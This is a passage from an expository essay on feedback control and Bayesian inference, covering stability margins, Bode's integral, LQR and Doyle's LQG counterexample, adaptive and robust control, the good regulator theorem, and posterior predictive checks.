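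The largest safe k comes from following a sine wave once around the loop. Integration delays the wave by a quarter of a cycle and multiplies its size by k/ω, where ω is its frequency in radians per day. The late report delays it by another ωτ radians. If the total delay is half a cycle, the wave comes back with its sign reversed, and the controller adds to the error when it should subtract. This happens at ω = π/(2τ), where each trip around the loop multiplies the wave by 2kτ/π. The wave dies out only if that factor is below one, so the loop is stable only if

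kτ < π/2

A one-day delay therefore limits k to about 1.57 per day. A designer who thought the delay was half a day would put the limit at 3.14 and consider k = 2 safe.

### Gain and phase margins

Engineers measure how far a loop is from instability with two margins. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's gain could change before the loop became unstable. The phase margin is how much more a wave that returns at its original size could be delayed before the loop became unstable, expressed as an angle (360 degrees is a full cycle). At the waterworks with a one-day delay, k = 1 gives a gain margin of 1.57 and a phase margin of 33 degrees. Halving k raises them to 3.14 and 61 degrees.

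Some loops also fail if the gain is too low. For example, a weak controller can't balance a broomstick. The MIT lecture *LQR and Robustness to Modeling Errors* (2026) therefore defines the gain margin in both directions, so a margin of 2 means the loop stays stable at any gain from half to twice the assumed value. The lecture describes this definition as slightly unconventional.

### Bode's sensitivity integral

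A stable loop can still make some disturbances worse. Let S(ω) be the factor by which the loop multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω, so that a value below one means suppression and a value above one means amplification. Hendrik Bode, an engineer at Bell Labs, found in the 1940s that

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0

This holds for a stable loop if neither the system nor its controller is unstable by itself, and if the loop either contains a delay or responds weakly enough to very fast signals, as physical loops do. ln S is negative wherever the loop suppresses disturbances, so it must be positive elsewhere.

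At the waterworks with k = 1, the loop reduces a 30-day cycle in the chlorine level to 21% of its size. But it amplifies cycles with periods between about 2.1 and 8.5 days, and it more than triples one with a period of 4.5 days. With k = 0.5, the loop amplifies cycles by a factor of 1.6 at worst, but 42% of the 30-day cycle remains. The designer can move the amplification to frequencies where disturbances are rare, or spread it thinly over many frequencies, but can't remove it. If the system is unstable without control, the integral equals π times the sum of the rates at which its errors grow, so amplification has to exceed suppression.

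### Optimal control with every variable measured

The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) sets feedback gains by optimization instead of hand tuning. The designer supplies a linear model, measures every variable in it, and chooses how heavily to penalize errors and control effort. LQR is the feedback rule with the lowest total penalty.

Take a system in which errors grow without control, dx/dt = x + u, with time in seconds, and let the cost be the integral of qx² + u². The optimal rule is u = −Lx, where L = 1 + √(1 + q). Suppose the actuator delivers m times the commanded action. Then dx/dt = (1 − mL)x, and the error dies out if mL is greater than one. L is more than 2 for any positive q, so the error still dies out with the actuator at half strength, and there is no upper limit on m.

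*Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin* (Safonov and Fan, 1997) credits P. K. Wong's 1975 master's thesis with proving that continuous-time LQR remains stable if the gains in all inputs are simultaneously halved or increased by any amount. In 1976 Safonov and Athans showed that it also has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. Tu (2017) gives a short proof of the gain result when the cost weights each input separately.

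An LQR loop doesn't amplify disturbances at any frequency, a stronger property that implies these guarantees. Bode's integral shows that no loop with a delay can have this property. LQR has it only because its theory assumes instantaneous measurement and action. In the example above, q = 1 gives a phase margin of 66 degrees and a tolerable delay of 0.52 seconds. With q = 10,000, the phase margin rises to 89 degrees, but the tolerable delay falls to 0.015 seconds because the controller acts so fast that a tiny delay is a large part of a cycle.

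LQR can still be a good choice in practice. In MIT's model of a magnetic levitation device, an LQR controller with its gain tripled had a phase margin of just over 80 degrees. A controller with only proportional and derivative terms had a margin of less than 30 degrees, with a similar peak control effort.

### Doyle's counterexample

Most systems have variables that nobody measures. The standard remedy, called LQG (linear-quadratic-Gaussian), is to estimate them with a Kalman filter and apply the LQR rule to the estimates. If the model is right, the filter does exact Bayesian updating and LQG has the lowest possible expected cost.

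By 1975 LQG was giving trouble in realistic design studies. According to Safonov and Fan, one such controller made a simulated Trident submarine surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. Did LQG have any guaranteed margins? In 1978 John Doyle showed that there are none. Tu works through his counterexample, which has two variables, of which only the first is measured:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w

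y = x₁ + v

Here w is random noise with variance σ² and v is measurement noise with variance 1. The cost to minimize is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The design has three steps:

1. The LQR rule is u = −f(x₁ + x₂), where f = 2 + √(4 + q).
2. The Kalman filter corrects its estimates of both variables with the same gain, d = 2 + √(4 + σ²).
3. The LQG controller uses the filter's estimates in place of x₁ and x₂.

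Suppose again that the actuator delivers m times the command. With both variables measured, the loop is stable whenever m is greater than 2/f, which is never more than one half. With the filter, stability requires, among other things, that

m < 1 + 1/(df)

Both d and f are more than 4, so an actuator 6.25% stronger than the designer assumed always destabilizes the loop. With q and σ² both equal to 1, the loop tolerates an actuator up to 8% too weak or 5.6% too strong. With both at 100, an actuator 0.7% too strong is enough to destabilize it. Raising q and σ² further makes the margin arbitrarily small. In Tu's example, where d and f are both 10,000, an actuator one part in a million too strong makes the loop unstable.

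The product df also determines how far a constant sensor error moves x₁ from its target. If the sensor always reads one unit too high, x₁ settles df units away, which is about 18 units when q and σ² are 1. With the same sensor error, a thermostat with integral action would settle only one unit away.

The filter's noise model helps to explain the fragility. If the actuator is too strong, the extra push acts on x₂ alone. But the filter's model includes only disturbances that act on x₁ and x₂ equally, so the true disturbance is outside its hypothesis class, and the filter corrects both estimates by the same amount.

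### How much the example proves

Noise that acts identically on both variables is an unusual assumption. It would be more natural for w to act only on x₂, where the control also acts. With q and σ² at 1, this change hardly helps, because an actuator 8% stronger than assumed still destabilizes the loop. But the designer can now set σ² to a million in the filter, whatever its real value, and the loop then tolerates anything from 0.52 to about 6 times the assumed actuator strength. Raising σ² further brings the margins close to those of LQR. In Doyle's version, no choice of q and σ² gives acceptable margins.

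Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, note that adding this fictitious noise makes the controller more robust but sacrifices some performance on the original cost, even with abundant data.

A missing measurement isn't enough to explain the fragility either. A PID controller that measures only y can control Doyle's system with K_P = 50, K_I = 62.5 and K_D = 10, if it smooths its output over about a hundredth of a second. It tolerates any actuator strength that is at least a third of the assumed value, though it tolerates less delay than the LQG controller (0.08 seconds compared with 0.13). Much of the fragility in Doyle's example therefore comes from optimizing against a model that the design treats as exact.

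Treating a fitted model as exact can nevertheless work very well. In *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) analyzed LQR and LQG controllers designed as if a model estimated from data were exact. They proved that if the estimated parameters are off by at most ε, the extra cost is at most proportional to ε². The guarantee for an earlier robust method, which allows for the error explicitly, was proportional to ε. Since ε typically shrinks as 1/√N with N samples, the first bound shrinks as 1/N and the robust method's as 1/√N.

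But the ε² result applies only when ε is small, and the robust method keeps the system stable under much larger errors. The constant in front of ε² also depends on the system and can be enormous. The result is compatible with Doyle's because, although a small enough error is harmless for any given system, how small it must be varies between systems, and no single size is harmless for all of them.

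Lee and colleagues measured how bad the constant can get. They used a version of Doyle's example in discrete time, where the controller acts at regular intervals, with a small number σ as both the measurement noise and the weight on control effort. For any learning method that turns N recorded runs into a fixed linear controller, the unavoidable extra cost grows in proportion to

1 / (N σ^(3/2))

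If σ is a hundred times smaller, the learner therefore needs a thousand times as much data for the same extra cost, even though part of that change is a better sensor. The cost of the best controller barely changes, so the system is hard to learn even though it isn't hard to control for someone who knows it. A system that is stable by itself can show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues concede that their main example is contrived, but say that similar sensitivity occurs in systems that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others.

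These bounds assume that the true system is in the learner's model class. In another variant, the learner estimates one actuator parameter but fixes a second at 1 + ε when its true value is 1. With enough data, the learner gets the first parameter exactly right, but the extra cost is still proportional to ε²/σ^(3/2), and more data does not reduce it.

Lee and colleagues also show that LQR loses its guarantee in discrete time even when every variable is measured. In their system, the actuator can be too strong by a fraction of less than 2√σ, which is 2% if σ is 0.0001. A simpler case shows why discrete time matters. If x doubles at each step and the controller subtracts 2m times x, the next value is (2 − 2m)x, so the error shrinks only if m is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5, the correction overshoots by more than the original error before the controller can act again. Postlethwaite (2000),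 replying to an engineer by email, pointed out that the margins approach the continuous-time ones as the sampling rate increases.

Ben Recht, one of the three who proved the ε² result, calls LQR's gain margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" in *At least it's an ethos?* (2026), because they vanish once a designer adds the Bayesian treatment of measurement noise. He concludes that optimal control is a useful scaffold for engineering design but can't serve as a general theory of decisions, and that real robustness comes from expertise and years of simulation and pilot programs. He also describes optimal control problems beyond LQR as inherently fragile, which goes further than Doyle's result that LQG has no guaranteed margin. An individual LQG design can still have a good margin, as the version with fictitious noise does, and its designer can check that margin.

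### Controllers that tune themselves

An adaptive controller adjusts its own gains as it runs, so it doesn't rely on a fixed model. By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proved that several such methods were stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, pointed out that the proofs all required the designer to know a structural fact about the system, roughly how sluggishly it responds to very fast signals. Nobody knows this for a real machine, because every machine has small, fast effects that the model leaves out.

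The methods change each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by another signal in the loop. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency, the product generally has a nonzero average, and the gain drifts in one direction for as long as the waves last. Rohrs and colleagues found that this can happen when the target signal contains a wave at a frequency where the system can't follow the designer's reference model, or when a disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, affects the output. In either case the gain may rise until it excites the fast effects and the loop becomes unstable.

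A small example shows the second route. The system is dx/dt = −x + u, with time in seconds and a target of zero, and the sensor reads y = x + 1 because of a constant offset. The controller sets u = −θy and raises its gain θ at the rate y². In the model, the loop is stable for every positive θ. But the actuator has two lags of 0.05 seconds each that the model omits, and they make the loop unstable if θ exceeds 44.

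The offset keeps y above zero, so θ never stops rising. The reading settles near 1/(1 + θ), so it keeps getting closer to the target and the controller seems to be improving. After about eight and a half hours, θ passes 44 and the system starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes y² larger, which raises θ even faster.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the published methods "cannot be used with confidence" in practical designs where the model omits some of the dynamics. One proposed fix was to vary the target signal enough for the controller to learn the right gains. They replied that the variation must be mainly at low frequencies, and that even then the controller might tolerate only an extremely small amount of model error.

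Another repair is a form of forgetting. If θ also decays by 0.1% of its value per second, it settles at about 9 in the example, far below the limit. An offset ten times as large would still push θ past 44, so the repair depends on knowing roughly how large disturbances can be. Engineers developed several such modifications after Rohrs's work, and adaptive control later came into wide industrial use, according to a timeline from the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021). *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (2017), an MIT doctoral thesis, derives conditions under which the signals in an adaptive loop stay bounded despite the missing dynamics, and finds that adaptation beats a fixed controller when the effect of those dynamics is small.

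### What robust control adds and costs

Robust control means designing one controller that works for every system in a set of possible systems. In a simple version, the real response can differ from the model's in size, timing or both, by up to a fraction r at each frequency. Let T be the largest factor by which the closed loop multiplies a wave in the target signal. MIT's lecture shows that the loop stays stable for every system in the set if T is less than 1/r. At the waterworks, T is 2.3 with k = 1, so the loop tolerates errors of up to 43%. With k = 0.5, T is 1 and the loop tolerates errors of up to 100%, but it lets through twice as much of the 30-day cycle.

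When several loops interact, the tolerable error also depends on which errors the designer considers possible. Recht's *Structured Uncertainties* (2026) describes two coupled loops that remain stable if the same gain error, smaller than a factor of 2, affects both. If the errors can also mix the two channels, the limit falls to 0.004. Testing each loop separately can miss this sensitivity. Doyle's structured singular value, written µ, measures how much error a system can tolerate for a pattern of errors the designer specifies.

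But µ is hard to calculate. Skogestad notes in *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* that even analysing a given controller with µ is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large problems. He adds that no method for finding the controller with the best µ is guaranteed to converge, and that the usual one often fails to.

A wide set of possible systems also makes the controller cautious, so it performs worse than necessary if the model was nearly right. A narrow set allows better performance but may leave out the real system, and then the guarantee no longer applies. The designer of a robust controller therefore faces a version of the Bayesian learner's problem, since the set has to contain the real system. This requirement is easier to meet than the Bayesian learner's, because the set can include effects nobody has modelled in detail, as long as someone can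 bound their size.

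## Whether a feedback controller is carrying out Bayesian inference

Robust control is only analogous to Bayesian learning, but some writers claim that a feedback controller is itself carrying out Bayesian inference. That could mean that the controller computes a posterior, that it acts as if it had computed one, or only that Bayesian theory explains why it works. These claims need different evidence, and a small estimation problem shows why people confuse them.

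### One jump, four methods

A quantity is 0 for 100 steps, then jumps to 10 and stays there. At each step the learner gets a reading with a noise variance of 1. The prior is flat, meaning that it favours no value over another. All the methods below revise the estimate in the same way:

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (reading − old estimate)

They differ in the gain. Ordinary updating assumes the quantity is constant and so averages all the readings, which makes the gain at the nth reading 1/n. A hundred steps after the jump, the estimate is about 5, with a stated standard deviation of 0.07, so it is some 70 standard deviations from the true value. The estimate takes 9,900 steps after the jump to come within 0.1 of the true value on average.

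Tempering with η = 0.1 counts each reading as a tenth of a reading. It discounts old and new readings equally, so the gain is still 1/n and the estimate is still 5. The stated standard deviation rises to 0.22, so the true value is 22 standard deviations from the estimate.

A fixed gain of 0.1 gives a plain feedback rule that uses no prior, likelihood or count of the readings. Its average error shrinks by a tenth at every step and is below 0.1 within 44 steps of the jump. But noise still leaves a typical error of about 0.23, however long the quantity stays constant, whereas the error from ordinary averaging had fallen to 0.1 just before the jump.

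Forgetting keeps Bayes' rule but multiplies the weight of past evidence by a discount, here 0.9, before adding each new reading. A reading from k steps ago counts as 0.9ᵏ of a reading, and the total weight levels off at 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Each new reading then supplies a tenth of the total, so the gain settles at 0.1 and the estimates match those of the feedback rule. Unlike the feedback rule, forgetting also gives a standard deviation for the estimate, 0.32.

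Forgetting may look like an ad hoc departure from Bayes' rule, but a Kalman filter reaches the same gain without one. If the filter assumes that the quantity follows a random walk with step variance s, and that the readings have noise variance r, its gain K settles where

K² / (1 − K) = s / r

With r = 1, a step variance of 0.011 gives a gain of 0.1. The stated standard deviation is again 0.32, which is larger than 0.23 because it allows for the quantity having moved since the older readings. So the feedback rule is exact Bayesian updating for a quantity that drifts in this way.

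The quantity in the example doesn't follow the random-walk model. Under that model, a typical step is about 0.1, and a jump of 10 is a 95-standard-deviation event. The filter recovers from the jump because its gain never falls below 0.1. The jump doesn't change the standard deviation the filter computes for its estimate, and for 26 steps the average error is more than twice that standard deviation.

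A Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class included jumps would beat all of these methods. For example, if it assigned a one-in-a-thousand probability to a jump at each step and expected new levels to be spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10, a single reading of 10 would raise the odds of a jump above 10¹⁷ to one and move its estimate to 9.9.

### Kalman filter divergence

In a linear system, a Kalman filter calculates its gain from its assumptions about the noise, regardless of how well it has been predicting. If it assumes that the quantity is constant, the gain falls towards zero and new readings soon have almost no effect. If the quantity then changes, the estimate fails to keep up, which engineers have called divergence since the 1960s. The failure is worst when the quantity keeps moving. If the quantity rises by 0.1 at every step, then after 1,000 steps the filter's estimate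 is about 50 too low, but its calculated standard deviation is 0.03. The error keeps growing while the calculated uncertainty shrinks. With a fixed gain of 0.1, the estimate would lag by only 0.9.

The usual fixes are forgetting, which gives older data less weight, and added process noise, which models the quantity as changing more than the engineer believes it does. Both keep the gain above a minimum, as does the fictitious noise used to make some LQG designs more robust.

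Baltieri and Buckley (2019) give a more realistic case in *Nonmodular architectures of cognitive systems based on active inference*. They simulated controllers that had to bring a one-kilogram block to rest at a target on a frictionless surface. An LQG controller did this well until the block was pushed by a steady outside force that the controller's model left out. Its Kalman filter's estimates of position and velocity then became inaccurate, and the block moved away from the target. A controller with integral action brought the block back, although its estimates were very inaccurate even without the force.

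Baltieri and Buckley take the LQG controller's failure as evidence against the idea that brains first estimate the state of the world and then act on the estimate. But the controller failed because its model did not include an outside force. If the designer had added the force to the model as another drifting quantity, the filter could have estimated it and the controller could have cancelled it.

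The waterworks shows how close this comes to integral action. Suppose now that each laboratory result arrives before the next dose, and that the controller lowers the dose by a tenth of the latest measured excess. Write u for the dose, d for the disturbance and v for the measurement noise, all measured from their usual levels, so the reading is u + d + v. The rule is

next u = u − 0.1 (u + d + v)

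Now call −u the estimate of d. The same rule becomes

next estimate = estimate + 0.1 (d + v − estimate)

The fixed-gain rule always sets the dose to minus a running estimate of the disturbance. If the disturbance follows a random walk whose steps have one ninetieth of the noise variance, that estimate is the posterior mean, and no controller using the same readings has a lower average squared error.

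### Is there a model in a thermostat?

In 2009 Kennaway challenged his readers to explain the success of controllers in Bayesian terms, or else to explain why nobody can. He added that he had looked for a Bayesian analysis of control systems in general and found only one author's, which he couldn't follow. His argument that a thermostat does without Bayesian inference, as he filled it in during the discussion that followed, runs roughly as follows:

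1. A model is a structure whose parts are related to one another as the corresponding parts of the thing modelled are.
2. A thermostat contains no such structure.
3. The designer may have a model of the room and the heater, but the designer doesn't put it into the thermostat.
4. The thermostat therefore reaches its goal without a model, and so without Bayesian inference.

One commenter rejected Kennaway's definition of "model". He said a controller has a model of its surroundings if the two share mutual information, meaning that someone who knows the controller's state can describe the surroundings more briefly. Kennaway replied that people on the forum used the word in his narrower sense everywhere else, and widened it only when discussing thermostats.

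The wider definition does identify a real relationship. The correlation of −0.999 in Kennaway's own 2015 simulation means that knowing the controller's output saves about 3.1 nats in describing the disturbance, if both follow bell curves. But shared information is easy to find, and another commenter remarked that even a rock is a model of the universe under the right interpretation.

On the second premise, Kennaway granted that the bent metal strip in a thermostat tracks the temperature, and that one could call this a trivial model with a single variable. But a thermometer can contain the same strip without controlling anything. The thermostat controls the temperature by following a rule that turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another, and that rule doesn't correspond to anything in the room.

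This seems right for the thermostat and less so for a controller with integral action. In the heated room, the integral controller's setting stabilized at 25 units in the cold spell and 20 otherwise, so it corresponds to something outside, and it keeps the room warm. But it's a poor record of the weather, because a setting of 25 could also mean that the heater has lost half its power on a mild day.

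The third premise drew the longest argument. A critic compared the thermostat to someone who blindly follows good instructions, whose success still depends on reasoning, even if someone else did it earlier. The critic added that people reuse old conclusions without working them out again, and nobody calls that irrational. Kennaway agreed that the designer has a model, but held that a finished device works only by what is in it, so anyone who wants to know how it works should look inside. Another participant observed that the two didn't disagree about any actual event.

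Kennaway and the critic were answering different questions. Kennaway's answer better explains how the device operates, but the critic's matters for predicting when it will fail, because the designer's beliefs about the delay, the heater's power and the sign of its effect determine which conditions the device can handle.

Another reply was that a PID controller is the Bayes-optimal controller for certain linear systems, cost functions and random signals. In those cases, its stored state would hold all the information a Bayesian controller could use, and one could convert either controller's state into the other's. The waterworks rule is a simple example. Kennaway thought people say "implicit model" when they expected to find a model but didn't find one.

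The commenter who made this reply conceded that one controller can be optimal for several different problems. A gain of 0.1 fixes only the ratio of step variance to noise variance. It suits a noise variance of 1, where the posterior's standard deviation is 0.32, and equally a noise variance of 100, where it is 3.2. Nothing in the waterworks controller indicates which case applies, since it stores a single number and no measure of uncertainty. Such a controller therefore does not compute a posterior, unlike a Kalman filter, which calculates a variance along with its estimate. It does act as if it had a posterior mean, provided that the disturbance is of the right kind.

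### Deriving PID control from active inference

A decade after Kennaway's challenge, Baltieri and Buckley (2019), in *PID Control as a Process of Active Inference with Linear Generative Models*, offered a Bayesian account of PID controllers. By their figures, these make up more than 90% of the controllers in industry. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which perception and action both reduce free energy, perception by changing the agent's estimates and action by changing its sensory data. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, which is the log loss of the agent's model on that data.

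Let y be the reading, m the agent's estimate of the true state and r the target. The agent's model is that the state returns to the target at a rate α. Leaving out constants and some similar terms for rates of change, the free energy is

F = ½ [π₀ (y − m)² + π_w (dm/dt + α(m − r))²]

The weights π are precisions, or inverse variances. They are large for signals that the model treats as reliable. The derivation then takes three steps:

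1. Make α enormous (100,000 in the simulations) and give the model's expectations far more weight than the readings. The estimate m then equals the target r, whatever the readings are.
2. Change the action a in the direction that lowers F. Assume that one more unit of action raises the reading, its rate of change and its acceleration by one unit each.
3. With e for the error r − y, the action then obeys da/dt = π₀ e + π₁ de/dt + π₂ d²e/dt².

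Integrating the last line gives the PID rule, with π₀ as the integral gain, π₁ as the proportional gain and π₂ as the derivative gain. On this reading, the less noise the model assigns to a signal, the more strongly the controller responds to an error in it.

The algebra is sound, but the first step changes what the estimate means. In a room at 15 degrees with a target of 20, the controller's "estimate" of the temperature is 20. An inspector's posterior moves towards the defect rate that best predicts the parts, while this estimate stays at the target and the controller changes the room to match. Baltieri and Buckley likewise describe an agent that imposes its desires on the world. They also acknowledge that real actions don't affect a quantity, its speed and its acceleration equally, and point out that one can rewrite any standard of good performance as a prior. If so, we learn little about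 a particular controller from being able to write it in Bayesian form.

The derivation suggests tuning the gains by adjusting the precisions to lower the free energy. In a simulation of 20 cars with cruise control, this reduced the accumulated error after a sudden disturbance such as wind, but it also made the cars' speed more variable and the controller more sensitive to sensor noise. The baseline was the same cars with randomly chosen gains, so the result doesn't show that the method tunes gains better than a competent engineer would.

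### What the good regulator theorem proves

Writers often cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970) as proof that anything which regulates well must contain a model. Conant and Ashby concluded that designers of regulators must make models and that the brain must work by forming models of its environment. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) still follows this strong reading in assuming that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense", though it denies that this makes the thermostat conscious.

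The theorem concerns a system in a random state S and a regulator that chooses an action R. S and R together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z, a measure of how spread out the outcomes are. The theorem establishes only that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in the same state, so R is a function of S.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator tosses a coin to choose between an action that leads to 19 degrees and one that leads to 20. If 20 is at least as common as 19 overall, always choosing the second action there makes the outcomes more concentrated and lowers the entropy, so the original regulator wasn't optimal. A coin toss is harmless only between actions with the same outcome, and then the regulator is simpler without it.

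*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out that a regulator's action can be a function of the state and still be constant. Suppose a cellar stays at 12 degrees in all weather as long as its door is shut. The best regulator keeps the door shut, so its action carries no information about the weather. Low entropy in the outcome also doesn't guarantee success, since a thermostat that reliably heats a house to 350 degrees Fahrenheit achieves it too. Conant and Ashby themselves noted that some optimal regulators aren't models, and called those regulators unnecessarily complex.

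They also dismissed regulation by error as "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method", because the error has to occur before the regulator can respond. A cow, by contrast, usually responds to cold air before its blood has cooled, because nerves in its skin sense the cold and its body makes more heat. Responding to causes in this way is better only if the regulator senses them well enough. In Kennaway's 2015 simulations, feedback did better than a method that perfectly cancelled most, but not all, of the disturbance.

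Later versions of the theorem come closer to Bayesian inference. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* covers regulators that observe only part of the system. If two observations lead to the same posterior over the system's states, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it computed the posterior and then used only that to choose its response. The post stresses that this result describes the regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure.

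Even as a result about behaviour, the theorem is limited. If every observation leads to a different posterior, any fixed rule meets its condition. The theorem also uses the correct posterior, so it does not cover a regulator tuned to a false model. Its regulator never observes the outcome it regulates, whereas a thermostat's input is almost entirely the temperature it regulates. When a commenter asked for a practical example, the post's author called the theorem's set-up a toy model.

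Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a result that covers thermostats. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable combined states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can then list the environment states that occur with it in that set, and treat the list as the agent's belief. Whenever the agent acts and receives a signal, its new belief includes every environment state that is still possible given its old belief, its action and the signal. The beliefs don't assign probabilities to these states, and they can include states that the evidence rules out.

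So every good regulator acts as if it had beliefs, but those beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one internal state, so its "belief" never changes. The beliefs of a thermostat that switches on at 19 degrees and off at 21 are hardly more interesting, since the temperatures it considers possible run from about 19 to 21 whether the heater is on or off. Virgo and colleagues put a detective, whose beliefs narrow with each clue, at the other extreme. They emphasize that the observer chooses which beliefs to attribute to the regulator, and they reject the conclusion that a designer must start by building a model.

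*A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* proves that an internal model in the control engineer's sense can always be given a Bayesian interpretation. This interpretation is degenerate, because the belief follows the disturbance over time and incoming data never change it.

Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle both define "internal model" so loosely that it covers systems that don't use one, so neither gives evidence that models are necessary. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the premises of Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem are very unlikely to hold in real settings. The claim that a controller acts as if it had a posterior is therefore informative only if it specifies the posterior's model and is backed by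 evidence that the controller does well because the world resembles that model.

### Does Bayesian theory explain why feedback works?

One commenter compared Kennaway's challenge to asking for a physical explanation of how cricketers who know no mechanics catch balls. Physics can explain the catch even if the cricketer has no equations in mind, and Bayesian theory might explain a controller in the same way. Kennaway accepted that a control model of the fielder, combined with the physics of the ball and tested against real fielders, would count as a physical explanation. He then asked what a Bayesian analysis of a PID loop would look like.

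A Bayesian analysis of the waterworks controller shows how large the gain should be, which feedback theory alone doesn't. If the variance of the disturbance's change per step is a ninetieth of the noise variance, the best gain is 0.1. A larger gain passes on too much noise, and a smaller one responds too slowly to the disturbance. The analysis also helps when a controller performs badly, because an engineer can work out what kind of disturbance it would suit and compare that with the actual disturbances.

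Viewing a feedback controller as Bayesian inference doesn't explain why feedback copes with events that the model treats as nearly impossible. That can be explained without probability. The fixed-gain rule recovers from a 95-standard-deviation jump because the error shrinks by a tenth at each step, whatever caused it, and integral action keeps correcting until no error remains.

Doyle's fragile LQG controllers, which are exactly optimal by Bayesian standards, are further evidence that optimality under a model isn't what makes feedback robust.

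Unlike a bare feedback rule, the Bayesian description does specify how far the next reading is likely to fall from the estimate. After the first reading that follows the jump, the fixed-gain rule and the random-walk filter both estimate about 1. Under the filter's model, the next reading should fall within about 2 of that estimate 95% of the time, but it is 9 away. The feedback rule makes the same correction but has no standard for judging whether an error of 9 is too large.

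## Using observed errors to detect and correct a wrong model

Bayes' rule doesn't compare the errors a model predicts with the errors it makes, so someone has to add that comparison. If the errors are larger than predicted, a person can revise the model, or a feedback rule can widen the model's prediction intervals until they contain the outcome often enough.

### Why the posterior can't show that the whole class is wrong

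A hypothesis's posterior probability is its share of P(e), the total probability of the evidence under the class. If the evidence were a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the shares would be the same. The two inspectors' count of 200 defective parts in 1,000 had a probability of about 3% under the true defect rate of two in ten, but about 2 in 10 trillion under a rate of three in ten and far less under one in ten. The posterior reflects only the ratio between the two tiny probabilities.

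Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, compare a statistician's use of Bayesian inference to the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one person relies on another whose interests differ. The principal is the statistician, and the agent is an idealized Bayesian who is certain that one of the hypotheses under consideration is exactly true. The statistician knows that this certainty is unwarranted. Gelman and Shalizi write that for the agent, the truth must be "always already partially believed before it can become known." By Doob's theorem, the agent is certain that it will find the truth even when its prior excludes the truth.

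### Predictive checks

In 1980 the statistician George Box proposed judging a model by P(e) itself. The prior and the likelihood together give a probability to every possible dataset. The analyst then calculates how likely the model was to produce data at least as improbable as those observed. For the first inspector, that probability is roughly one in a trillion.

Posterior predictive checks are a later variant that uses the fitted model. Suppose another inspector allows every constant defect rate from zero to one, all equally likely beforehand. In a shift of 1,000 parts, 60 are defective in the first half and 140 in the second, because the cutting tool is wearing down. The posterior concentrates near 0.2. The check then has four steps:

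1. Draw a defect rate at random from the posterior.
2. Simulate a shift of 1,000 parts at that rate.
3. Calculate a number, called the test statistic, that measures some feature of the simulated shift.
4. Repeat this many times and find the share of simulated shifts whose statistic is at least as large as the real one.

If the statistic is the total number of defects, the simulated shifts average about 200 with a standard deviation of 18, so the real total looks ordinary. If the statistic is the number of defects in the second half minus the number in the first, the simulations average zero with a standard deviation of 13, while the real figure is 80. Fewer than one simulated shift in a billion would have a difference that large. The inspector knows that the model is wrong and that the defect rate rose during the shift, which is a reason to check the tool.

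Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American voting that assumed income had the same effect on voters in every state. Graphs of the fitted curves against survey data showed that the effect differed between states. When the analysts let it vary in the model, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the improved model failed too, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

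Gelman and Shalizi argue that this kind of checking is an essential part of Bayesian data analysis but isn't itself Bayesian updating. Updating moves probability between stated alternatives, whereas a check can reject a model when nobody has an alternative. They point out that physicists at the start of the twentieth century could tell that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. (Sensitivity analysis, which Jewson also reviews, is different again. The analyst reruns the analysis with slightly altered models to see whether the conclusions change, which compares models with each other and not with the data.)

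Passing a check means little unless the check would probably have caught the fault. In the worn tool example, the model passes the check on the total, and somebody has to think of comparing the two halves of the shift to find the fault. Some statisticians also object that posterior checks detect too little, a natural worry when the same data are used to fit and test the model. With enough data, though, every model fails some check. Gelman and Shalizi therefore take it for granted that a model is false and check whether its faults spoil the particular conclusions they want to draw.

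### A larger class, or "none of these"

A Bayesian can reply that the model class should have included tool wear from the start, and that anyone willing to consider a model outside the class should add it and update over the larger class. Gelman and Shalizi do this when they can. Given two rival theories of how voters choose parties, they would rather fit a model that includes both as special cases than calculate which is more probable. But they don't think this expansion can ever be complete, because a prior over everything compatible with existing knowledge would be too unwieldy to compute or interpret.

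The learner could instead reserve some probability for "none of these", but it would need a further assumption to update. Suppose the first inspector gives "none of these" 1% and splits the rest equally between one in ten and three in ten. To update, the inspector needs the probability of the data under each option, and "none of these" has no such probability until the inspector specifies one.

The inspector might take the catch-all, "none of these", to mean that every sequence of good and defective parts is equally likely. Then 200 defects in 1,000 parts count against it by 167 nats relative to a defect rate of three in ten, and the inspector becomes practically certain that it is false, although "none of these" is literally true. If the catch-all instead means that the rate is constant but unknown, with all rates equally likely, it ends up ahead of three in ten by about 96 million to one.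 But it is then one more definite hypothesis, and the worn tool would prove it wrong too. Gelman and Shalizi cite work by Fitelson and Thomason for the related point that adding a catch-all generally changes the posterior substantially, even if its likelihood can be calculated.

### Feedback on the miss rate

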